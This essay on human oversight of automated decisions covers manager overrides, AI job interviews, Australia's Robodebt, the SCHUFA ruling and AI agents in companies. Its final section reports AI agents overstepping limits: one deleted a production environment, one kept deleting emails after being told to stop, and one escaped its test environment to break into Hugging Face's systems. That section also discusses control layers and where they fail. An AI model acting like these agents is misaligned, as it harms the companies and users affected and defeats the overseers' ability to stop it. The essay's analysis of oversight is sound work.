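It takes many overrides to tell whether a manager is skilled or lucky. A manager who guesses will get at least six out of ten right 38 per cent of the time, so ten overrides are too few to judge her skill. She would get at least 65 out of 100 right less than 1 per cent of the time.

One objection to requiring reasons is that experienced people often know things they can't put into words. A firm could allow each manager a small number of unexplained overrides and check from the results whether her instinct improves decisions. Hoffman and colleagues point to later theoretical work in which a cap on exceptions is sometimes the best policy. A required reason can also become a formality if managers learn which phrases the form accepts, so someone has to check a sample.

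More seriously, managers' scores from ordinary months may be misleading when the market changes. A manager whose overrides have lost money for years might still be the first to see that house prices have stopped rising. So her right to ask for a pause in purchases should not depend on her record of overriding individual prices.

### Interviews by machine, decisions by people

Software can also collect the information and leave the decision to a person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with about 70,000 job applicants. They randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, to be interviewed by a human recruiter, or to choose between the two. In every case, human recruiters assessed the interview and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed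 Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), and the AI interviewer belonged to the recruitment firm that took part.

In its main results, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) compares 53,660 applications assigned directly to the AI or a person. For the same number of applicants, AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more people still employed after 30 days, which professional recruiters had not predicted. Because starts and 30-day stays rose by almost the same amount, people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to last a month as those hired after an interview with a person, but the recruiters found more of them. To fill the same number of jobs for a month, the firm would need about 15 per cent fewer applicants.

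However, about 7 per cent of the AI interviews had technical problems, and recruiters took about twice as long to review them, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. A month is also a short time to judge a hire, even in a job with high turnover.

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar system for junior technical jobs. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw the AI's report and others saw only the CV and an automatic score based on it. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. Of those chosen with the report, 46 per cent passed, against 29 per cent of the others. This difference of 17 percentage points is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about 1 to 34 points.

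A second experiment with 34,493 applicants made the AI interview part of the normal application process. Finalists did 20 points better, but this time the margin of error included zero. Two of the researchers worked for the company that sells the system. Passing an interview also doesn't show that someone will do the job well.

The report seems to have helped partly by checking claims on CVs. In the second experiment, about 21 per cent of applicants who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no ability. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96 per cent of the AI's yes-or-no judgements about skills.

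Much of the burden fell on applicants. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and three-quarters of those invited did not complete it. Aka and colleagues cite another experiment, by Avery and colleagues, in which an AI-assessed interview put off women and the best-qualified applicants most. An employer that looks only at its finalists will not notice which applicants it lost this way.

In both studies, the recruiters kept the formal authority to choose, but an AI interviewer that picks the follow-up questions also determines what a recruiter can find out. In the system Aka and colleagues studied, recruiters could open the full transcript and video but usually relied on the AI's ratings instead. Part of the real authority therefore moved to the software, even though it never recommended anyone.

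### Authority as a reason to make an effort

Letting people decide makes use of what they already know, and it can also give them a reason to find out more. The refund clerk, for example, has less reason to ring the courier if the software usually overrules her. The economists Athey, Bryan and Gans applied this argument to AI in 2020. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) summarises their result that a firm that wants effort from its staff may keep a decision away from an AI even when the AI performs better.

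Suppose a buyer who rings his suppliers every week has a 50 per cent chance of discovering a decisive fact, such as a coming strike. Anyone who knew it would order correctly. Without it, the software orders correctly 80 per cent of the time and the buyer 70 per cent. If the software has the final say, the buyer makes fewer calls and his chance of discovering the fact drops to 10 per cent.

| Who decides | Orders that are right |
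|---|---|
| The buyer | 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85% |
| The software, using any fact the buyer finds | 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 80% = 82% |
| The software, unless the buyer records a fact, if he still makes his calls | 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90% |

The firm does better with the buyer in charge than the software, even though the software outperforms him when neither has special information. Once the software is right more than about 83 per cent of the time on its own, the firm does better with the software in charge. A firm that buys a better version should therefore reconsider who decides.

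The last row, the override rule from the car parts example, gives the best result here, but only if the buyer keeps ringing his suppliers. He might keep ringing because a recorded fact always overrules the algorithm, or he might feel that the job is no longer his and stop. In the model, authority is also the main source of motivation, but a firm could instead pay for useful information or give people more feedback. There is still little evidence on this. Espinal Maya found that only 14 of 120 papers on people and AI at work dealt with how decision authority is allocated.

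### Credit for gains

Management accountants have long held that managers should answer for what they control. If head office signed the lease, a shop manager answers for staff hours but not for the rent. By this principle, when a pricing analyst is not allowed to change an offer, the loss on the house should fall to the executives who set the buying targets and restricted the analysts. At Zillow, the job cuts affected about 1,600 of more than 6,400 employees, while Barton stayed on as chief executive until 2024.

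The principle also applies to gains. Suppose a branch earned $450,000 a year under its old ordering method and would have earned $500,000 by following new software without exception. With the manager's overrides, it earned $520,000. The manager should get credit for the last $20,000, and the people who chose and maintain the software should get credit for the other $50,000. They would then also answer for the shortfall in a year when the software did worse than the old method. The $500,000 is hard to establish because the firm has to estimate it from recommendations that nobody followed.

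The principle has well-known weaknesses. Control is rarely complete, and a manager who answers only for what she controls has little reason to prepare for the rest, for example by finding a second supplier in case the first is hit by a strike. The economist Bengt Holmström showed that a manager's assessment can include results outside her control if they help reveal how well she worked. If every house-buying company lost money in the same month, one company's loss is weaker evidence of poor management than if its rivals had made a profit.

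People who use AI may also get less credit for good results than blame for bad ones. In "Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content" (2024), Earp and colleagues asked about 1,800 people in four countries to judge someone who had produced a helpful or harmful text. Participants generally gave less credit for a helpful text from a standard language model than for one from a model trained on the person's own writing. Blame for a harmful text mostly did not differ significantly by type of model.

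This difference may be partly fair. Someone who presses a button has done little to deserve praise, but should still have checked the result. The participants were members of the public judging short scenarios about writing, and a boss who knows her staff may judge them differently. But if managers face this imbalance, it could distort their decisions about when to overrule software. Suppose an override gains $1,000 six times out of ten and loses $1,000 the other four times, so the firm gains $200 on average. A manager who gets half the credit for gains and all the blame for losses would average −$100 (0.6 × $500 − 0.4 × $1,000), so she leaves the software alone. She would also be the nearest person to blame if she overruled it and lost.

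A firm can reduce this problem by judging a year's overrides together and giving gains and losses the same weight. It also has to review the cases where the manager did nothing. Otherwise, her safest course will be never to overrule the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes a case in which automatic pricing listed thousands of products at a penny each and cost small sellers up to £100,000. A manager who notices such a price and lets it stand has more to answer for than one who gave a good reason for an override and turned out to be wrong.

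## Welfare debts and credit scores: when the law requires a human decision

A shop that lets software set its prices mostly risks its own money, but when a government reclaims a welfare payment or a bank refuses a loan, a mistake does much of its harm to the person affected. Many countries have laws meant to keep a person involved in such decisions. That person could sign a decision without thinking about it, so the law also has to specify what else they must do. Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm while almost nobody checked its software, though a human check alone would not have fixed the scheme.

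### How Robodebt worked

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and by law each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. Under the Robodebt scheme, the government tried from 2015 to 2019 to recover money from people who had supposedly reported too little. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined what happened. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of the inquiry's report and explains the method.

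Software compared the earnings each person had reported with the annual total that employers had given the tax office. When the two differed, the Department of Human Services wrote to the person and asked for an explanation online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or confirmed that the annual total was right, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had named, often the whole year. If the average for a fortnight was too high for the benefit the person had received, the software recorded a debt.

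The department had compared these figures for years, but it used to treat a difference only as a reason to investigate. A compliance officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, require the employer to provide details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. It left the compliance division's telephone number off them so that people would have to respond online. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during this phase.

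The scheme also moved the burden of proof to recipients, who had to show what they had earned as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had since gone out of business. In the trials of 2015, only about 40 per cent of people had contacted the department, so it could expect to average the income of most of the others. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

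### One false debt

The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes a student who had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. The department averaged the student's income over the whole year. The example below follows the same pattern, with invented figures and simplified benefit rules. In the example, a student can receive a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

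| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$50 |

The software calculates an entitlement of 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 a fortnight and treats the other A$450 as an overpayment, which adds up to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The department also added a 10 per cent penalty to many debts, which would bring this one to A$6,435. The student, who owes nothing, would have to repay almost all of the A$6,500 received.

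Averaging does no harm if somebody earns the same amount every fortnight, but it creates a false debt for people who earned most of their money when they were not claiming. Irregular income is common among people who need benefits. According to The Conversation, about 53 per cent of Australian casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods.

An officer who opened the student's file might have noticed that the job ended in December. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, point out that front-line staff use discretion where rules are missing or unclear, and that an organisation loses this safeguard when software takes over. But an officer who follows a bad rule gets the same bad result as the software, since both divide A$26,000 by 26 and get A$1,000. In 2015 the department had run a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff handled the cases but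 still relied on the employer's figures if nobody replied.

### Five years of warnings

Several people recognised the mistake early, including lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | The department's own lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal sent to Cabinet in March 2015 does not mention averaging |
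| Early 2017 | Newspapers report false debts, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examines the scheme | Officials mislead the Ombudsman, who reports that the debts are accurate on the available information |
| 2017 onwards | Tribunal members cancel debts because averaging cannot prove what someone earned | The Department of Human Services corrects those cases and continues averaging |
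| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advise in a draft that the law does not permit averaging | Nobody asks for a final version or acts on the draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged income alone cannot prove a debt | The government stops raising debts on this basis in November |

The lawyers could give these warnings without knowing anything about software, because they only had to check the division of annual income by 26 against a law about actual fortnightly income.

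The tribunal came closest to stopping the scheme. If the department thought the tribunal's decisions were wrong, it could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal for a ruling. Instead it fixed each case by gathering other evidence and otherwise ignored the tribunal's reasoning. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily use them. When a woman named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

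For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful, which made matters worse. A review that accepts what officials tell it can do more harm than no review, because critics then have to argue against the reviewer as well as the officials.

### Who paid and who answered

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It also settled a class action for A$112 million, including legal costs, and a court approved the settlement in June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reported that the claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence.

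On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement, under which the government pays another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the settlement covers about 125,000 people, so payments would average A$3,800 each. The claimants' law firm expects to start paying them before the end of the year, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) estimates the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which apparently includes cancelled debts. The government had expected the budget package behind the scheme to save A$1.7 billion.

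Money could not repair all of the harm. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised alleged debts against them, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Neither department reviewed the scheme as a whole in response to those deaths.

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It also found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. They included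 Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services, and Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development and later became prime minister.

The agency did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It had too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because key admissions made during the investigation could not be used in a criminal court. Compelling people to answer may help investigators learn more while leaving prosecutors with less evidence they can use.

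An official who is cleared of corruption may still have failed to do their job properly. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct. Individuals were held to account much more than after the trading accidents at Knight and Citigroup, but this happened years after the debts, and taxpayers bore the cost.

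### When a credit score is the decision

The Australian officials accepted that their department had issued the debts, but in a German case the company that produced a credit score denied that it had made a decision.

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on them and to delete entries they considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal how much weight each factor carried. It argued that it only provided information and that lenders made the decisions.

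On 7 December 2023 the European Court of Justice rejected this argument. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant, continue or end a contract. The German court that referred the case found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

The judges wanted to close a gap in the law. If they had treated only the lender as making a decision, applicants would have had to ask the lender for an explanation, but it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would not have had to explain it. In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation in an Austrian case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. It ruled that the company responsible must explain in plain terms how it used the person's data to reach the result, and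 that handing over a formula is not enough.

The court did not define "draws strongly", but a lender can measure how much a score influences its staff. Suppose it gives loan officers the same 200 test applications, showing half the officers a low score on every application and the other half a high score. If officers refuse 90 per cent of the applications when the score is low and 15 per cent when it is high, the score determines the outcome of most applications. If the figures are 55 and 45 per cent, the officers are relying mostly on something else.

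Counting how often officers agree with the score is less reliable. Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications with low scores and refuse 970. At the first, officers read every file and approve the 30 applicants whose score left out something important. At the second, officers spend ten seconds on each file and approve 30 more or less at random. The agreement rate is 97 per cent at both, but only the first lender's officers have decided anything.

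The ruling is based on the score's influence, so it might apply to both lenders. That seems harsh on the careful officers, but it is reasonable for applicants, who need to be able to challenge a wrong score at its source, however carefully the officer reads the rest of the file.

### What the law requires in 2026

The SCHUFA ruling interprets Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Other laws now regulate human involvement in different ways.

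| Law | What it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects | Bans them unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions with no "meaningful human involvement" | Generally allows them if the person is informed, can comment, can obtain human intervention and can contest the decision |
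| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The design of high-risk AI systems | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use those systems | They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| California's law of September 2026 | Decisions to fire workers | Employers may not leave the decision to AI alone |

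Where Article 22 allows an automated decision because of a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision instead. The wording in the table applies unless lawmakers adopt that change.

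Britain used to have the same rule as the EU. Its new Act largely replaces the ban with safeguards, but keeps tighter restrictions on decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. To judge whether human involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's characteristics or behaviour. A loan officer who always follows the credit score would probably not count as meaningfully involved. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

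The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that assess creditworthiness, rank job applicants or decide on public benefits. The two articles require that somebody can oversee the system effectively, but not that a person makes each decision. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for such systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

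In October 2025, California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar rule on firing. The word "alone" is open to dispute, as "solely" is in Article 22. An employer could have a manager confirm each dismissal the software proposes and then claim that a person had decided.

Article 22 would have covered Robodebt, because its division by 26 was automated processing. The AI Act probably would not have, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A law aimed at advanced AI can therefore fail to cover a simple calculation that harms hundreds of thousands of people.

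### Can people do what the law asks?

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that such laws work. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two faults with them.

The first is practical. The policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, but research suggests that people do this badly. They accept wrong recommendations, overrule right ones and sometimes add prejudices of their own. They are also poor at watching for rare faults, as the crash in Tempe showed.

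Green's second objection is that if oversight does not work, a rule requiring it gives false reassurance. An agency can introduce a questionable algorithm on the grounds that a person will check the results, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. Without the rule, the agency might have to show that the algorithm was good enough to use. Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm before they adopt it, to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and to submit both to public review.

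A recent experiment supports the first objection. In "No Thoughts Just AI" (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI. When participants had no AI, or one without racial preferences, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The AI's recommendations influenced even some participants who thought little of them. In an earlier experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

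These results partly reflect the task. If two candidates are equally qualified, choosing either is reasonable, and bias shows only across many choices. A recruiter who sees one vacancy at a time cannot detect it, however carefully she reads. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on case-by-case approval to prevent discrimination. They are weaker evidence about errors visible in a single file, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name.

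Green's argument is also too sweeping if it means that people can never improve on an algorithm. In the bird-identification experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues reported, people and AI together did better than either alone. But Green's demand for evidence beforehand does not depend on that claim. Human oversight works for some tasks and fails for others, which gives an agency all the more reason to find out whether it works for the task at hand.

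### What an overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight can become an illusion of control and set out what would make it effective. The overseer needs the right information and must be able to notice and interpret signs of a problem. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and enough time and resources to do so.

Robodebt's compliance officers lacked most of this. Part of the evidence comes from a whistleblower in the department. A minister's office dismissed the whistleblower's claims in January 2017, but the Royal Commission later concluded that the department had tacitly confirmed some of them by introducing a manual check.

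| What an overseer needs | What Robodebt's officers had |
|---|---|
| Information | They could not check results against evidence people had already provided, according to the whistleblower |
| Authority | Instructions made it harder for them to correct errors, according to the whistleblower |
| Time | The department sent as many letters in a week as officers had once reviewed files in a year |
| Willingness | Managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved |

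Any one of these gaps could have made the check ineffective. The authority to cancel a debt is of little use to an officer who can't see the payslips, or whose manager counts each cancelled debt as a lost saving.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish oversight of single results from oversight of the whole system, which looks for patterns across many cases. The second kind can catch the bias that Wilson's participants missed. It could also have caught Robodebt's central error, because the trial showed that most people were not replying.

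The researchers tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. This shows that the framework can expose gaps on paper, but not that overseers who meet all the conditions catch more mistakes.

An organisation can find that out by planting errors. Suppose a lender adds 100 test files to its officers' normal work. The score is wrong in 50 of them, for a reason a careful reader could find in the file, and right in the other 50. The results below are invented.

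| | Overrides when the score is wrong | Overrides when the score is right |
|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 40 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Officer B | 3 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Officer C | 40 of 50 | 38 of 50 |

Officer A is overseeing the score, while Officer B signs off on whatever the score indicates, and the lender would struggle to claim that B's involvement was meaningful. Officer C catches as many errors as A but overrides nearly everything, so a lender that counted only the errors caught would rate C and A equally. If most officers are like B, the lender should check whether they had enough time and could see the relevant pages before blaming them.

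Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought of, and officers may be more careful if they suspect a test. The Department of Human Services could have tested averaging itself more simply. It had years of files in which officers had obtained the real fortnightly figures from employers. Before the first letter went out, a few staff could have compared 200 of those with the averaged figures in perhaps a week, which would have shown how many debts were false.

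### Decisions that nobody can change

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes an "accountability sink". An airline takes a passenger off a flight, and she complains to the employee at the gate. The employee is following a policy and cannot change it, and the passenger cannot reach whoever wrote it, so her complaint has no effect. Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. An organisation that takes discretion away from its staff also removes their accountability, and it creates a sink unless someone else becomes accountable.

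Robodebt fits this description well for the people who received its letters. The letters gave no phone number, officers were told to send callers back to the website, and debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. A tribunal could cancel one person's debt but could not stop the department from averaging everyone else's income.

Davies's idea fits the people at the top much less well. Ministers and heads of department could have ended the scheme at any time, and in November 2019 the government ended averaging with an announcement. They lacked some of the information that should have prompted them to end the scheme, partly because officials had withheld it. Davies's idea explains why recipients' complaints had so little effect, but it does not excuse the officials who knew about the legal advice. A better procedure would not be enough, because people also hid things, so the Royal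 Commission recommended a legal duty for departments to help the Ombudsman with investigations.

The SCHUFA case is a clearer example. The lender could attribute a refusal to the score, SCHUFA could say that the lender had made the decision, and neither had to explain it. The court ended this by making the company that calculates the score responsible for it.

A newer Australian system may have the same flaw. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), people who challenge its assessments can get a review, but the reviewer can only order another assessment by the same system. If that is accurate, the right to a review gives people little protection, because the system will probably repeat a mistake when given the same information.

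A right to contest a decision is useful only if a reviewer can replace the result and the people affected know that a machine was involved and how it reached its answer. Most people who received Robodebt notices did not know this. The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language, provide a clear path to review, and make the underlying rules available to independent experts.

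Even then, appeals help mainly those who make them. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that Australia's reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better than they address the scandal's structural causes. Carney, a former tribunal member, had criticised the legality of averaging while the scheme was running. A department could extend the effect of individual appeals by agreeing in advance to stop using a rule after a set number of losses. For example, if a tribunal cancelled ten debts for the same reason, the department would have to stop applying the rule behind them until it won an appeal or Parliament changed the law. Under such a limit, the tribunal's early decisions could have halted averaging for everyone, including people who never replied to a letter.

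## AI agents in companies: permissions, approvals and blame

Robodebt's software repeated one calculation, which a lawyer could check by hand. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so nobody can check them all in advance. If a company gives an agent an employee's permissions, it can do anything those permissions allow, including things the employee would never consider. In December 2025 an agent at Amazon reportedly deleted the system it was working on.

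### The deleted environment at Amazon

Kiro is an AI agent that writes software and can also change running systems. Amazon sells it to other companies and uses it internally. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, had let Kiro make some changes in mid-December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which a service runs. This took down a system used by customers for 13 hours.

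The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve such a change, but nobody did.

Amazon disputed the story and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting. Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence, saying that any other tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The Financial Times had also reported a second outage. Amazon first said that this outage had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then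 called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December outage differ less than they seem to, because in both the engineer's permissions were too broad and the agent could use all of them. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could also have deleted the environment, but most engineers would hesitate to delete a working system to fix a fault in it. The term "user error" also leaves unclear who made the error, because somebody had given the engineer those permissions. With this explanation, Amazon blames the person nearest to the accident, as in Elish's crumple zone.

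Afterwards, AWS required a colleague's review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. This is a sensible precaution whether a person or an agent makes the change. Programmers outside Amazon have had similar accidents. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a database while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website.

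### The outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping website had four serious failures in one week in March 2026, including one that stopped customers from paying for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) compares press reports of internal documents with the company's denials. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* covers a reported approval rule, and Amazon responded to the reports in a statement.

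| | Press reports of internal documents | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The part AI played | "GenAI-assisted changes" contributed to a series of incidents, though someone deleted this reference before the meeting about them | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI |
| Approval | Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes | The company introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |

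NDTV, relaying a report by Business Insider, describes a broader 90-day rule that required two people to review every change to about 335 critical systems. If the rule applied whether or not an engineer had used AI, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while still requiring more approvals. The public statements don't settle this.

In the incident that Amazon linked to AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Because the engineer made the change, narrower permissions for the tool would not have helped, but a limit on how far any one change could spread might have. Amazon conceded that its systems had let the engineer's error do more damage than it should have.

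The figures in NDTV's report suggest that a skipped approval lost Amazon more orders that week than AI did. Amazon's coding assistant Q contributed to an outage on 2 March that lost about 120,000 orders. Another outage on 5 March lost 6.3 million, after someone made a change without formal approval. An approval rule needs a system that rejects unapproved changes, or people in a hurry will go around it.

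Senior sign-off also takes a lot of time. If 20 junior engineers each make five AI-assisted changes a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 25 hours a day, which is full-time work for three senior engineers. One senior engineer working alone would have less than five minutes for each change. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) connect this to the old management idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise. They argue that companies need to establish how many agents a person can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors.

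### The layers of an agent's boundary

A company can limit an agent in several ways at once. For an agent that handles refunds in an online shop, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | "Pay only if the courier confirms the loss" | The agent misreads or disregards them |
| Permissions | The agent's account can pay refunds but cannot change a customer's bank details | Somebody grants more access than the work needs |
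| Spending and volume caps | At most $100 a refund and $2,000 a day | The cap leaves out some accounts or payments |
| Approval | A person must confirm before the agent deletes a customer's account | The person confirms without checking |
| Logs | The system records each action and the evidence for it | Nobody reads the record in time |
| A way to stop it | The duty manager can cut off the agent's access | The harm is already complete |

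Written instructions are the weakest layer of control over an AI agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an AI safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and kept going when she told it to stop. Both her original instruction and her order to stop were only text for the model to interpret.

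Permissions are hard limits because the connected system enforces them. The agent should therefore have its own account with narrow rights instead of using an employee's. With a separate account, the log also shows which actions were the agent's and which were the employee's.

For the same reason, the stop control should cut the agent's access at the connected systems. A message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent complies. Even a control that works instantly cannot restore a deleted database, so approval and backups matter more for actions that cannot be undone.

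Any layer can fail, including a technical one. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in July 2026 in which an AI system escaped its test environment through an unknown security flaw. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, taking about 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because it was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set. OpenAI had told it to attack software, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on a barrier that failed.

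### Why a cap on each refund is not enough

Suppose the refund agent is allowed to pay up to $100 per claim. One night a group of fraudsters finds wording that the agent accepts as proof of loss, and submits 600 claims for $95 each. Every payment is within the limit, and by morning the shop has lost $57,000.

With a daily cap as well, the payment system would allow a refund only if

refund ≤ $100 and total already paid today + refund ≤ $2,000.

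With the daily cap, the agent would pay 21 of the claims, or $1,995, and hold the rest for a person. The shop would lose about 3.5 per cent of what it lost without the cap.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, point out that a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. In their example, which is about separating duties, an employee may be allowed to draft a payment instruction and to approve payments, but should not do both for the same payment. The limits on a sequence therefore have to cover who did the earlier steps and in what order, as well as the total amount.

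The shop also needs a limit per customer, or the agent could settle a $450 claim as five refunds of $90. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent, one daily cap has to cover them all, because ten separate caps would allow $20,000 a day.

A cumulative cap can also delay payments to honest customers. If 2,000 genuine claims for $60 each arrived on the morning after the depot fire, the agent would pay 33 and stop. The duty manager should then be able to raise the cap for the day, after checking that the fire explains the claims. The agent should not be able to raise it, however good its explanation.

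### An experiment with three kinds of permission

Many companies rely on a person to approve whatever the caps do not cover. In August 2026, Yan tested this arrangement on 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven were overreach, actions that nobody had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

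The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- In the first group, people approved or refused every action.
- In the second, a language model had screened the actions beforehand. It let eight run and passed ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.
- In the third, people set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

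| | Approval of each action | Automatic screening | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests for approval per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
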